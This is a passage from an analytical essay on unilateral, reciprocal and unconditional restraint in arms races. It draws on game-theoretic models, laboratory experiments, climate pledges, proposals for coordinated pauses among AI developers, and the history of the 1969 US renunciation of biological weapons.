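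A sincere state that restrains gets 2α + 2 if the other is sincere and loses α if it isn't, an average of 0.5 − 0.25α. Racing would get it 0.25α on average, so it is willing to restrain as long as α is no higher than 1. If α is between 0.5 and 1, sincere states restrain and exploiters don't, so each can tell whether the other is sincere. Exploiters sometimes pretend to be sincere if α is below 0.5, and nobody restrains if it is above 1.

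In general, for any t below one half, α has to be between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t).

| Initial trust (t) | Smallest first step that deters exploiters | Largest first step that sincere states will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The range becomes very narrow but never disappears, and Kydd concludes that sincere states can always find a way to reassure each other, however suspicious they are at first. At 5% trust, though, a government would have to know its rival's beliefs and payoffs with implausible precision to choose the right step.

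The result also depends on both types losing the same amount when they restrain alone. With the earlier payoffs, a sincere state loses 2 points and an exploiter loses only 1. The same calculation then gives a usable range only if initial trust is at least 44%, and even then the first step would need higher stakes than the final agreement. A sincere state in that position needs a step that makes an exploiter lose more, such as scrapping the factory in the earlier example.

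### How much a step changes the rival's mind

A step can be useful even if some exploiters would also take it. In the assurance game, B restrains only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that A is sincere and will do the same. Suppose B starts at one half and knows that a sincere state would take the step 90% of the time, since domestic opposition might sometimes prevent it. If an exploiter would take the step with probability f, then after seeing it, B's confidence in A is

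(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × f) = 0.9 / (0.9 + f).

This is two thirds when f is 0.45, so the step is enough only if exploiters would take it at most 45% of the time. If they would take it 30% of the time, B's confidence rises to 75%, but if they would take it 60% of the time, it rises only to 60% and B keeps racing. A more suspicious rival needs much better evidence. If B's confidence starts at 25%, the step persuades B only if exploiters would take it at most 15% of the time, and if it starts at 10%, at most 5%.

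Doing nothing also affects B's opinion. If exploiters would take the step 45% of the time, B's confidence in a state that doesn't take it drops from 50% to about 15%. A sincere government may therefore lose trust by waiting once its rival expects a gesture.

### First moves in the laboratory

*Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981) tested one element of GRIT, the wording of the announcement. The 48 participants each played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a simulated partner that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After the tenth round, some participants received a handwritten note offering to cooperate if the participant did too, and others received one that promised cooperation outright and explained that this was how both players could get the most points. The rest received no note.

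Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the partner was easiest to exploit. This supports Osgood's preference for an invitation over a demand, although the unconditional note also gave a reason to cooperate, which may explain part of the difference. In the Magdeburg experiment, commitment reduced agreement, but the experimenters had imposed it.

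Yoder and Haynes had participants play Kydd's game. As his model predicts, sincere players found it easiest to recognise each other and cooperate when the first round had intermediate stakes. But the effect was much smaller than predicted. Even the best signals left players quite uncertain, and sincere pairs often competed. Low initial trust also made cooperation considerably harder, whereas in the model sincere players can overcome low trust by starting with smaller stakes.

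One reason may be that people judge signals by what they already believe. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) ran survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds in response to a costly signal, so the signals pushed opinions further apart. In the example above, an official who believes exploiters would take the step 80% of the time will raise his confidence from 50% to only 53%, while a colleague who puts that figure at 20% will reach 82%.

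### When American officials believed Soviet signals

Governments have more time and information than participants in an experiment, but they make similar mistakes. In *Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation at Boston College, Bowen (2021) examined nine cases in which the Soviet Union tried to show that its intentions were defensive. He judged that American officials recognised five of the signals as sincere and wrongly dismissed the other four.

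| Kind of signal | Believed | Not believed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | SALT I and SALT II talks | Proposal of 10 May 1955 |
| Troop reductions | 1960 and 1988 | 1956 |
| Political agreements | Helsinki Accords (1975) | Austrian State Treaty (1955), Basic Principles Agreement (1972) |

Bowen argues that officials were more likely to believe a Soviet signal if Soviet leaders had risked their own political positions by going against the armed forces, the security services or other members of the elite. This mattered more to officials than how much the Soviet Union itself gave up. For example, in the negotiations that led to the Helsinki Accords, the Soviet leadership accepted Western demands on human rights and the movement of people and ideas, despite objections from the KGB. Henry Kissinger, who had shown little interest in the talks, came to believe that the Soviet side was sincere.

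However, too much political risk could weaken a signal. When Mikhail Gorbachev announced troop cuts in 1988, American officials thought he meant it but feared his opponents would overthrow him and reverse the policy. Taking a political risk did not always persuade the other side, either. Richard Nixon's administration largely ignored the Basic Principles Agreement, even though Soviet leaders had tried to show they were taking a risk for it.

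Three of the four failures date from 1955 and 1956, when John Foster Dulles was secretary of state. Dulles often assumed that the Soviet Union made conciliatory moves because it was weak. That assumption may explain those failures as well as Bowen's theory does, and Bowen accepts that officials' existing views of the Soviet Union sometimes led them to ignore its signals.

Two of Bowen's other findings are less encouraging for a government thinking of going first. American officials believed that Nikita Khrushchev's 1960 troop cut was genuine but remained wary of his intentions, so a convincing step did not necessarily produce trust. Arms control negotiations also reassured them more than troop cuts did. Bowen studied only how one democracy judged one autocracy, and officials in Moscow or Beijing may look for different evidence.

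### Too small to convince or too large to risk

Some scholars doubt that a state can find a step of the right size. Yoder and Haynes attribute this objection to offensive realists, who think states have to assume the worst about each other. In their view, a frightened state can't safely take a step large enough to convince its rival, and any step that is safe for a sincere state is also safe for a hostile one. Heinrich reports a similar argument by Daniel Druckman, a scholar of negotiation, who thought reciprocity more often resulted from improving relations than caused them.

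The usual reply is that a state can start with small steps it can reverse. If its rival is willing to cooperate, these may start a cycle of mutual restraint, and if not, the state has lost little. Downs and Rocke quote a bolder plan that the physicist Richard Garwin proposed in 1985. The United States would temporarily take half of its nuclear forces out of action by sending half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and putting half its bombers into storage. If the Soviet Union did the same within six weeks, the arrangement would become permanent.

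But a dishonest government can take a reversible step as safely as a sincere one. A Soviet government seeking an advantage could have buried half its silos too, and dug them out later. In the example where A stops a tenth of its programme, the step is worthwhile if there is at least a 9% chance that B shares A's preferences, provided hostile rivals don't reciprocate. If half of them would reciprocate to lure A into stopping completely, the required chance rises to about 35%. If all of them would, it rises to 50%, so starting with a small step gives A no protection.

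A series of small steps may be more convincing than one. If an exploiter would take each of two steps 60% of the time, deciding on each separately, then seeing both steps raises B's confidence from 50% to 69%, just above the two thirds it needs. If every exploiter that takes the first step also takes the second, B learns almost nothing from the second. Bidgood cites a related point by the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which has kept its word on small matters will keep it on larger ones, where it has more to gain by cheating.

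Supporters of GRIT disagree about how substantial the early steps should be. Heinrich explains that Osgood wanted some reduction or reorganisation of military forces to reduce the threat to the rival. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist who developed a similar strategy, preferred actions with mainly psychological value. Symbolic actions are safer, but a state that intends to exploit its rival can also take them without giving up much.

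A long halt is a better test of a government's intentions than a short one. An exploiter may be happy to stop work for six weeks, but after two years it could lose engineers and much of its lead. A government can therefore signal good faith through what it gives up, even though it remains free to resume work at any time. Kennedy and Gorbachev each took a reversible step of this kind when they halted nuclear tests, as did the American and Soviet governments when they began withdrawing tactical nuclear weapons in 1991.

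A more basic objection is that mistrust may not be the main problem. Horowitz sympathised with unilateral initiatives but thought their advocates treated the Cold War as a conflict of wills when it was a conflict of national interests. He also pointed out that workers in arms factories depended on the Cold War for their jobs. If he was right, a rival might understand that a government was sincere and still prefer to race.

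How long to wait for a reply is hard to judge, because a frightened rival and a hostile one may both keep building at first. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to be frightened or hostile, and that a frightened B would ignore a step half the time and a hostile B 90% of the time. After one unanswered step, A should put the chance that B is frightened at 36%. After two the chance is 24%, and after three it is 15%. Osgood was right that one unanswered step proves little, but the next step becomes harder to justify each time B fails to respond.

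## The case for pledging to stop only if others stop

A government that makes several conciliatory gestures and gets no reply has given something up each time. With a reciprocal pledge, it gives up nothing until its rivals agree to stop too, and it can still use its own restraint as a bargaining chip. But nobody has to stop building until enough parties have signed, and the pledge contains a threat, often unspoken, to keep building if others refuse.

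### The pledge in three games

Suppose A and B can each sign the same pledge: "I will restrain if you have signed this too. Otherwise I will race." Assume for now that anyone who signs has to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that doesn't sign will race, which gives these payoffs.

| Prisoner's dilemma with pledges | B signs | B doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A doesn't sign | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

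If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by not signing. If B doesn't sign, A loses nothing by signing, whereas an unconditional promise to stop would leave A with 0 if B raced. But A gains nothing by signing alone, so there is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs.

In the assurance game, each side gets a payoff of 4 if both sign. But if B restrains without signing, perhaps because its parliament won't ratify the pledge, the strict wording requires A to race, and A gets 3 instead of 4. A can avoid this by promising to restrain if B signs and remaining free to choose if B doesn't.

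If A has assurance game payoffs, the pledge also spares it from guessing whether B has them too. When the pledge is enforced, B will sign even if it has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, because it prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, so A gets 4 either way.

Without enforcement, a B with those payoffs might sign and then cheat. Suppose A has a probability d of discovering this in time to race too. B gets 1 if A finds out in time and 4 if it doesn't, so cheating is worth 4 − 3d to B on average, and B does better by keeping its word if d is above one third. A more decisive weapon requires better verification, because if racing alone were worth 10 to B instead of 4, A would need a 78% chance of catching it.

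The pledge is harder to make credible in chicken. If a machine carried it out automatically, B would get at most 1 by refusing to sign, because A would race, so B would sign and get 3. In practice, A's government has to decide what to do after B refuses and races. It gets 0 by racing and 1 by stopping, so it would rather stop. In Schelling's terms, "we will race if you do" is a warning in the prisoner's dilemma, where A would want to race anyway, but a threat in chicken, where it would not. If B realises that A won't carry out the threat, B refuses to sign and gets 4, while A gets 1, the same as if it had promised to stop whatever B did.

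The threat may still work if B isn't sure whether A would race. If B thinks A would race with probability q, refusing to sign is worth 4(1 − q) to B, which is less than the 3 it gets from signing if q is above 25%. If B would lose 10 points in a collision, a chance of about 7% is enough. But a worse collision also makes A less likely to carry out the threat. Someone who says that a race to build powerful AI would be ruinous for everyone, and then threatens to join it, is asking rivals to believe he would do something he has called ruinous. A rival that doesn't share his fear is harder to persuade, because it considers a race tolerable. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it would sign only if q were above one third.

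### What conditional commitments can achieve in theory

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a much more general result about promises that depend on other promises. One of their examples is a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer never leaves a spouse worse off, for the same reason that A loses nothing by signing the pledge.

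In any game where two players each have a finite number of choices, suitable conditional commitments can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other did its worst. Players remain free to make no commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each state can secure 1 by racing, so pledges can support mutual restraint, but also a lopsided deal in which A always restrains and B does so half the time, worth 1.5 to A and 3.5 to B. Conditional promises therefore make cooperation possible without settling its terms. As Kalai and colleagues point out, two people who can choose among many contracts will probably have to talk before they sign the same one.

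The proof assumes that each commitment can respond to the other side's, so both must be visible and irrevocable. The theorem holds even in the game of chicken because any punishment is automatic. The proof also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, but *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extended the result to players with private information. Kalai and colleagues set out to map what is mathematically possible and accept that their commitment devices may not be "natural" in real life.

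The wording of a conditional pledge also matters. If two states each promise to match whatever the other does, they can keep their promises either by both showing restraint or by both racing. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment instead of its action. Similarly, treaty obligations often begin only once enough governments have ratified.

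### Thresholds and free riders

When there are more than two parties, someone has to decide how many signatures are enough. Economists use the term "assurance contract" for a promise that takes effect only if enough others make it. Crowdfunding websites use them when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed that if donors get a refund when a project falls short, voluntary gifts will pay for it whenever it is worth its cost to them, under fairly demanding assumptions about how donors reason.

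A game in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) illustrates the choice of threshold. Five players each have 10 points to keep or give to a common project. Each gift earns 6 points for every player, including the giver.

| Number of players who give | Each giver gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 |
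| 4 | 24 | 34 |
| 5 | 30 | – |

In this five-player game, a player who gives alone loses 4 points, but any two or more who give together do better than if nobody gave. If three players sign a pledge that takes effect only when at least three have signed, they get 18 points each and the two outsiders get 28 each. If four players will give regardless of what the fifth does, the fifth gets 34 by staying out and 30 by joining. It will join only if its refusal would stop the other four from giving, so only a threshold of five gets everyone to join.

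But a threshold of five also gives every player a veto. If each player independently signs with 90% probability, all five will sign only 59% of the time, while at least four will sign 92% of the time.

The better threshold depends on how much harm an outsider can do. If four of five countries cut their emissions, they achieve most of the climate benefit. But if a single developer could cause a catastrophe with some technology, a pledge that leaves one developer outside may achieve little.

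### Do people keep to "I will if you will"?

A reciprocal pledge is more likely to work if the parties tend to match each other even when nobody forces them to. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested for this tendency in 44 students in Zurich. The students played once in groups of four, and each had 20 tokens to keep or invest in a project that paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token invested. A selfish player would invest nothing. The students stated in a table how much they would invest for each possible average investment by the others, knowing that the table might determine their actual payment.

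Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who invested more if the others did. Thirteen invested nothing, whatever the others did. Six roughly matched the others up to about half of the tokens, then invested less as the others invested more. In a 2009 replication of the study by Fischbacher and colleagues, Herrmann and Thöni found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia but a different mix of other types.

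Even the conditional cooperators tended to give slightly less than the others' average, and only about 12% of the entries in their tables were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains why cooperation usually declines in repeated games of this kind. If everyone gives 90% of what the others gave last time, contributions will halve in about seven rounds, or sooner if there are free riders. An informal understanding that each side will roughly match the other could break down in the same way, even if most of those involved want it to last.

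Binding conditional offers did better in Reischmann's experiment, in which 195 participants played the game above in groups of five for 20 rounds. In some groups, players chose whether to give. In others, each player stated how many others had to give before he would, and a computer found the largest set of gifts that satisfied everyone's conditions.

| Average rate of giving in the last ten rounds | Simple choice | Conditional offers |
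|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits from the project | 60% | 93% |
| Each player has a 20% chance of not benefiting | 53% | 81% |

The figures for the uncertain version include only the players who stood to benefit. The conditional groups did about as well as the others in the first few rounds, then pulled ahead as players learned to coordinate. When everyone benefited, every conditional group had at least four of its five players contributing during the last four rounds. In the uncertain version, contributions in the conditional groups collapsed at the very end, partly because some players' attempts to free-ride brought down the whole arrangement.

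Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, emphasise that offers to contribute only if others do let players cooperate without risk. In the experiment, this depended on a computer that ensured nobody contributed unless their condition had been met. Governments have no equivalent way to enforce their conditions, and they rarely get 20 attempts to cooperate, as the players did.

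### Conditional promises in climate policy

Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) argued in *How to design climate negotiations* that individual pledges followed by reviews would not solve the climate problem. They wanted a common commitment, ideally to a global carbon price, on the principle of "I will if you will". A single price is easier to reciprocate than a list of different national targets. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2015) add in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* that each country could still use a tax, tradable permits or a mixture of the two. At Paris, countries chose their own targets instead.

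Schmidt and Ockenfels later compared these approaches in the laboratory in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (2021). In groups of four, people with different costs and benefits chose whether to join a negotiation, and those who joined negotiated in one of three ways. Under individual commitments, each participant decided what to promise. Under a complex agreement, every participant had to approve the same list of separate contributions. Under a uniform commitment, each participant proposed a common minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound everyone who had joined.

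| When promises were enforceable | Individual | Complex | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the negotiation | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Average commitment, as a share of the best possible | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Average contribution, as a share of the best possible | 45% | 48% | 83% |

Under the uniform rule, nobody has to give more than he proposed, which protects cautious negotiators. A participant who raises the lowest proposal also raises everyone's contribution along with his own. Under the complex rule, most groups failed to agree. The uniform rule outperformed the others even when promises were unenforceable, but enforcement helped it more than it helped the others.

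These results support a common rule over separate pledges, but a single number to base that rule on may be harder to find for weapons than for carbon. Equal limits on warheads can affect states very differently, depending on their allies, geography and conventional forces.

The European Union's 2007 climate pledge is a real-world example of a conditional offer. EU leaders committed to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020 whatever other countries did, and offered to cut them by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU repeated the offer around the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit but judged that other countries had not done enough. It never adopted the higher target for 2020, though its emissions still fell by more than 20%.

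The offer may have failed partly because it was small. The additional cut amounted to only about 1% of the world's emissions, so the United States or China had little reason to change its own policy in return. An advocate of bargaining chips would add that the EU had already promised two thirds of the full 30% cut without asking for anything in exchange. But other governments might have ignored a fully conditional offer as well, in which case the unconditional 20% at least committed the EU to some reduction.

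### Reciprocal pauses for AI developers

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Evaluators would test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and any similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause similar work. Work would resume only after an investigation, once developers had adequate safeguards in place.

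Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme, which combines a capability trigger with a collective response. The developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses first, and the others pause because similar models may be dangerous too. Each member therefore promises to stop because of a competitor's test result, which requires considerable trust in whoever runs the test.

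| Version | Who decides when work can resume | What keeps developers to it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Contract between developers | The developers together | Contractual penalties |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor's access to their models |
| Law | A regulator | Investigations and fines |

They consider the shared auditor the most promising compromise for the near term but eventually want legal requirements, because a company bound only by contract could decide to pay the penalty and carry on. They acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the scheme's benefits.

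Competition law is a particular problem for reciprocal pledges because American and European authorities may treat an agreement between rivals to stop work as an illegal restraint of trade. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make independent commitments without discussing them, and that they should avoid retaliating against companies that don't take part. Both suggestions make a pledge less reciprocal. A company that can't coordinate with its competitors may have to promise to stop regardless of what they do, and it has less leverage over them if it can't retaliate. Using an auditor or regulator as an intermediary might preserve more of the reciprocity.

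Under a 2026 proposal, individual researchers, rather than companies, would pledge to stop for a set number of months any work that makes AI more capable, if enough of their peers at the leading American and Chinese companies made the same pledge. They could take leave, refuse to do anything except safety research, or walk out. A website would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the company. The idea comes partly from the scientists who agreed not to create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

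The threshold protects researchers from stopping alone, but they could still lose their jobs, and those in the United States on work visas might then have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China may face greater government scrutiny. A total of 250 signatures could also come from just three companies, with 125 at one, 98 at another and 27 at the third. A walkout would then help the companies whose staff hadn't signed. A separate minimum for each company would prevent this, but it would let the staff of any one company block the pause.

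### Waiting, vague conditions and excuses

If everyone promises to stop once the others do, they may all wait and keep building. In the pledge game, A loses nothing by signing, but for real governments and companies, signing takes time and political capital. Suppose signing lowers A's payoff by half a point but adds 2 points if B also signs. Signing is then worthwhile only if A thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B will sign. Two governments that both think the chance is lower will refuse a pledge that would benefit them both. Publishing the number of signatures may help, since each one makes the next signer less pessimistic, though a low count could have the opposite effect.

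Vague conditions cause trouble before and after a pledge takes effect. The EU's offer depended on whether other countries' efforts were "comparable" and adequate, which was easy to dispute. Alaga and Schuett don't define how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause or how similar another model must be to fall under it. They also worry about manipulation, since a company that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and the leader might do so to hold back its competitors.

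Honest mistakes can do as much damage. Suppose two states have stopped, and each has a 5% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other is cheating. If one false alarm ends the arrangement, it has a 36% chance of lasting ten years. If the states instead rely on one neutral inspector who makes mistakes at the same rate, the chance is 60%. This is a good argument for using a neutral inspector and for allowing time to investigate before either state resumes work.

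A government can also use an unmet condition as an excuse to keep racing. Even if it prefers racing to mutual restraint, it can promise to stop if its rivals do, as long as it expects them to refuse. If mutual restraint would leave it one point worse off and the pledge has a 5% chance of taking effect, signing lowers its expected payoff by 0.05 points, and the good publicity may outweigh that loss. Whether a pledge is an excuse depends on whether others could realistically meet its condition. A pledge that names a few rivals, sets a date and lets an outsider judge compliance is much harder to use as an excuse than a promise to stop once the whole world does.

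For the same reason, signing a reciprocal pledge is weak evidence of a government's intentions. Even a state whose first choice is to be ahead will sign an enforceable pledge, because it prefers mutual restraint to a race. The pledge can therefore help stop a weapon even when states distrust each other, but it builds much less trust than a unilateral step that requires sacrifice. A refusal is stronger evidence if the terms are fair and everyone believes that the pledge will be enforced. If enforcement is doubtful, a state may refuse out of the same fear that is leading it to build the weapon.

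## The case for stopping whatever others do

If too few parties sign a reciprocal pledge, they may all go on building. Someone who thinks the work is wrong or not worth doing may want to stop whatever the others decide. A government using Osgood's GRIT also starts by restraining itself without asking for anything in return. But it does this to win its rival's trust, so the policy has failed if the rival never responds.

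### Reasons that don't depend on a reply

The simplest reason to stop is that the thing isn't worth having. A weapon may be so unreliable, or so likely to harm its owner's people, that state A is better off without it whether or not state B has it. A's payoffs might then look like this.

| A's payoffs | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | 1 |
| A races | 2 | 0 |

Racing leaves A one point worse off in either column, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. A would still like B to stop, but having its own weapon wouldn't protect A from B's.

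A different argument is that taking part is wrong even if others will do the work instead. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can get a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. He opposes such work, but if he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would apparently have to say that George should accept. Williams thought this was a mistake because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

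In the prisoner's dilemma, if A's objection to racing outweighs one point of payoff, restraint is A's better choice whatever B does. Someone who considers racing absolutely forbidden wouldn't put a number on the objection. The usual reply to Williams is that George puts his own integrity ahead of the lives of the people his replacement's weapons will kill. This reply is stronger against a government, which has a duty to protect its citizens and may fail in that duty by refusing a weapon.

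A firm rule can also protect people who doubt their own future judgement from later temptation. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, supported rules for a different reason. It showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy afresh each time than by binding itself to a rule, because people's expectations of future policy affect what they do now.

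Suppose a company has said it will stop at a certain danger level, and that when it gets there, stopping will be right 80% of the time and continuing will be right the other 20%. Continuing when it should stop does 10 units of harm, and stopping needlessly does 5. A rule without exceptions therefore does 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of harm on average. If managers can make exceptions, and talk themselves into one in half the cases where they should stop, the average harm is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 units. Allowing exceptions is better only if managers would misuse them in fewer than one in eight of those cases. An exception for what competitors are doing is especially easy to misuse, because there is nearly always a competitor that hasn't stopped.

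Finally, an unconditional halt may establish a norm or warn people of a danger. A government that gives up a weapon unconditionally can say that the weapon isn't worth having, while one that offers to trade it away has to present it as valuable. A company that stops at great expense may also convince people of a danger more easily than one that offers to stop if its competitors do. This argument applies only if others are paying attention.

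| Reason for stopping | Does it hold if no rival follows? |
|---|---|
| The thing is useless to its owner | Yes |
| It could harm its owner in an accident | Yes, though a rival's accident may still harm the owner |
| Taking part is wrong | Yes, unless only consequences count |
| A rule protects against later temptation | Yes, if stopping alone is the right choice |
| Stopping creates a norm or an alarm | Only if someone else responds, such as the public or a government |

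### What the United States gave up in 1969

The United States had been developing biological weapons for about 25 years when Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) found no sign that he had discussed the decision with Moscow first.

Nixon's administration was already under pressure over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, open-air tests of the nerve agent VX, and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea. In May 1969, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons. National Security Council staff summarised the findings for a meeting on 30 October. Biological weapons were cheap and potent, but their effects were hard to predict or confine. If an enemy used them first, the United States would take too long to detect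 the attack and infect the enemy in return, and in an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

The staff considered whether the United States should keep a full biological arsenal, only weapons meant to incapacitate people, research into both attack and defence, or defensive research alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, favoured the last option. It was also the only one that would let the United States support a British draft treaty banning biological weapons.

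By the army's own calculations, the biological weapons worked. Bidgood and Revill note that large trials on land and at sea had made the army much more confident in them, and according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon ended the programme just as it had reached fruition. But the United States already had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal. It also had reason to worry that other countries would copy the programme, since the CIA had warned in 1964 that any reasonably modern state could acquire some chemical or biological weapons without much difficulty. A nuclear superpower gains little from a cheap weapon of mass destruction and has a lot to lose if poorer countries get one too.

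The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) set out the terms.

| | Given up | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | All use, even in retaliation, and all programmes except defensive research | Research into methods of attack where defence required it |
| Chemical weapons | First use of lethal and incapacitating agents | Stockpiles for retaliation, and the use of tear gas and herbicides |

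Nixon kept the weapons that seemed useful against the Soviet Union and gave up those that didn't. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and officials generally agreed that the Soviet Union was better equipped for chemical war in Europe. The argument for keeping the American stockpile was that retaliating with gas would force Soviet troops to wear the same cumbersome protective clothing as their opponents.

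The November decision didn't settle what to do about toxins, the poisons that living organisms make. Botulinum toxin comes from bacteria, but it is a chemical and doesn't spread between people, so officials could have argued that the army was still free to keep it. In February 1970, Nixon renounced toxin weapons too, including those made artificially. Leaving them out would have been awkward, because a factory growing bacteria for their toxins would have looked to a suspicious rival much like one making germ weapons. Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its entire biological stockpile.

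According to Bidgood and Revill, Nixon treated this as a military and political matter and left it out of his memoirs. The case is therefore a good test of whether governments will give up a useless weapon, but it provides little evidence about whether they will give one up because they think it is wrong.

### A treaty and a secret programme

Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970, American officials saw signs that Moscow might accept a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the following year the Soviet government submitted a draft of one. On 5 August 1971, the two countries released identical texts of what became the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which states began signing in April 1972. Bidgood and Revill think the renunciation helped bring this about. They also point out that the United States considered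 its nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union more important.

The treaty took effect in March 1975, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months after agreeing to the treaty text. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work.

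This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival races when the other side is bound to restrain, except that Soviet officials may not have believed that the United States had stopped. The Americans announced the destruction of their stocks, published more about their research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility, which he did. Sergei Rogov, the director of a Moscow institute that studies the United States, later told Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas that he thought the Soviet military wouldn't have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them.

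American intelligence used a Soviet officer who was secretly working for the FBI to pass Moscow false information that the United States still had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called this "a horrendous mistake" and thought it might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists. They also thought it might have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax production enormously, the Bangor Daily News reported in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

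In his 2014 testimony, however, Leitenberg said the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if false information changed how much anthrax the Soviet Union made, but not whether it kept a programme. CISSM attributes much of the responsibility for maintaining the programme to a small group of scientists, who may have wanted it to continue whatever the United States did.

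### Did the United States lose any leverage?

Suppose the United States had the payoffs in the first table of this section, while the Soviet Union had those of the prisoner's dilemma. If talks failed, the United States would restrain anyway and the Soviet Union would race, for payoffs of 1 and 4 respectively. A binding American promise to restrain would lead to the same result, so it would give up no leverage. If both countries had prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the same promise would lower the American payoff without a deal from 1 to 0.

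This assumes that the Soviet government knew how little the weapons were worth to the United States. If it didn't, the Americans could have bluffed by threatening to keep building them. As with the threat behind a reciprocal pledge, a rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would prefer an enforceable deal if it thought there was more than a one in three chance that the United States would otherwise keep building. Nixon gave up the chance to bluff when he renounced the weapons.

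But the bluff could have secured only a Soviet promise, which the United States got anyway. It had no way to tell whether Moscow was keeping its word. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Inspection was the concession worth having, but CISSM notes that the American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification from the British draft.

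If the United States had kept its programme until the Soviet Union accepted inspectors, as an advocate of bargaining chips could recommend, it might have waited a long time, because Soviet governments of the period generally refused to admit foreign inspectors. Meanwhile, it would have had to keep replacing stocks that decayed in storage and defending a programme whose political damage the National Security Council staff considered unacceptable. The United States probably lost very little leverage by renouncing the programme, but we can learn little from this about giving up weapons that a government really wants.

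### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned how to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals, into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread the viral genes, and Berg put off the experiment without an agreement that anyone else would do the same.

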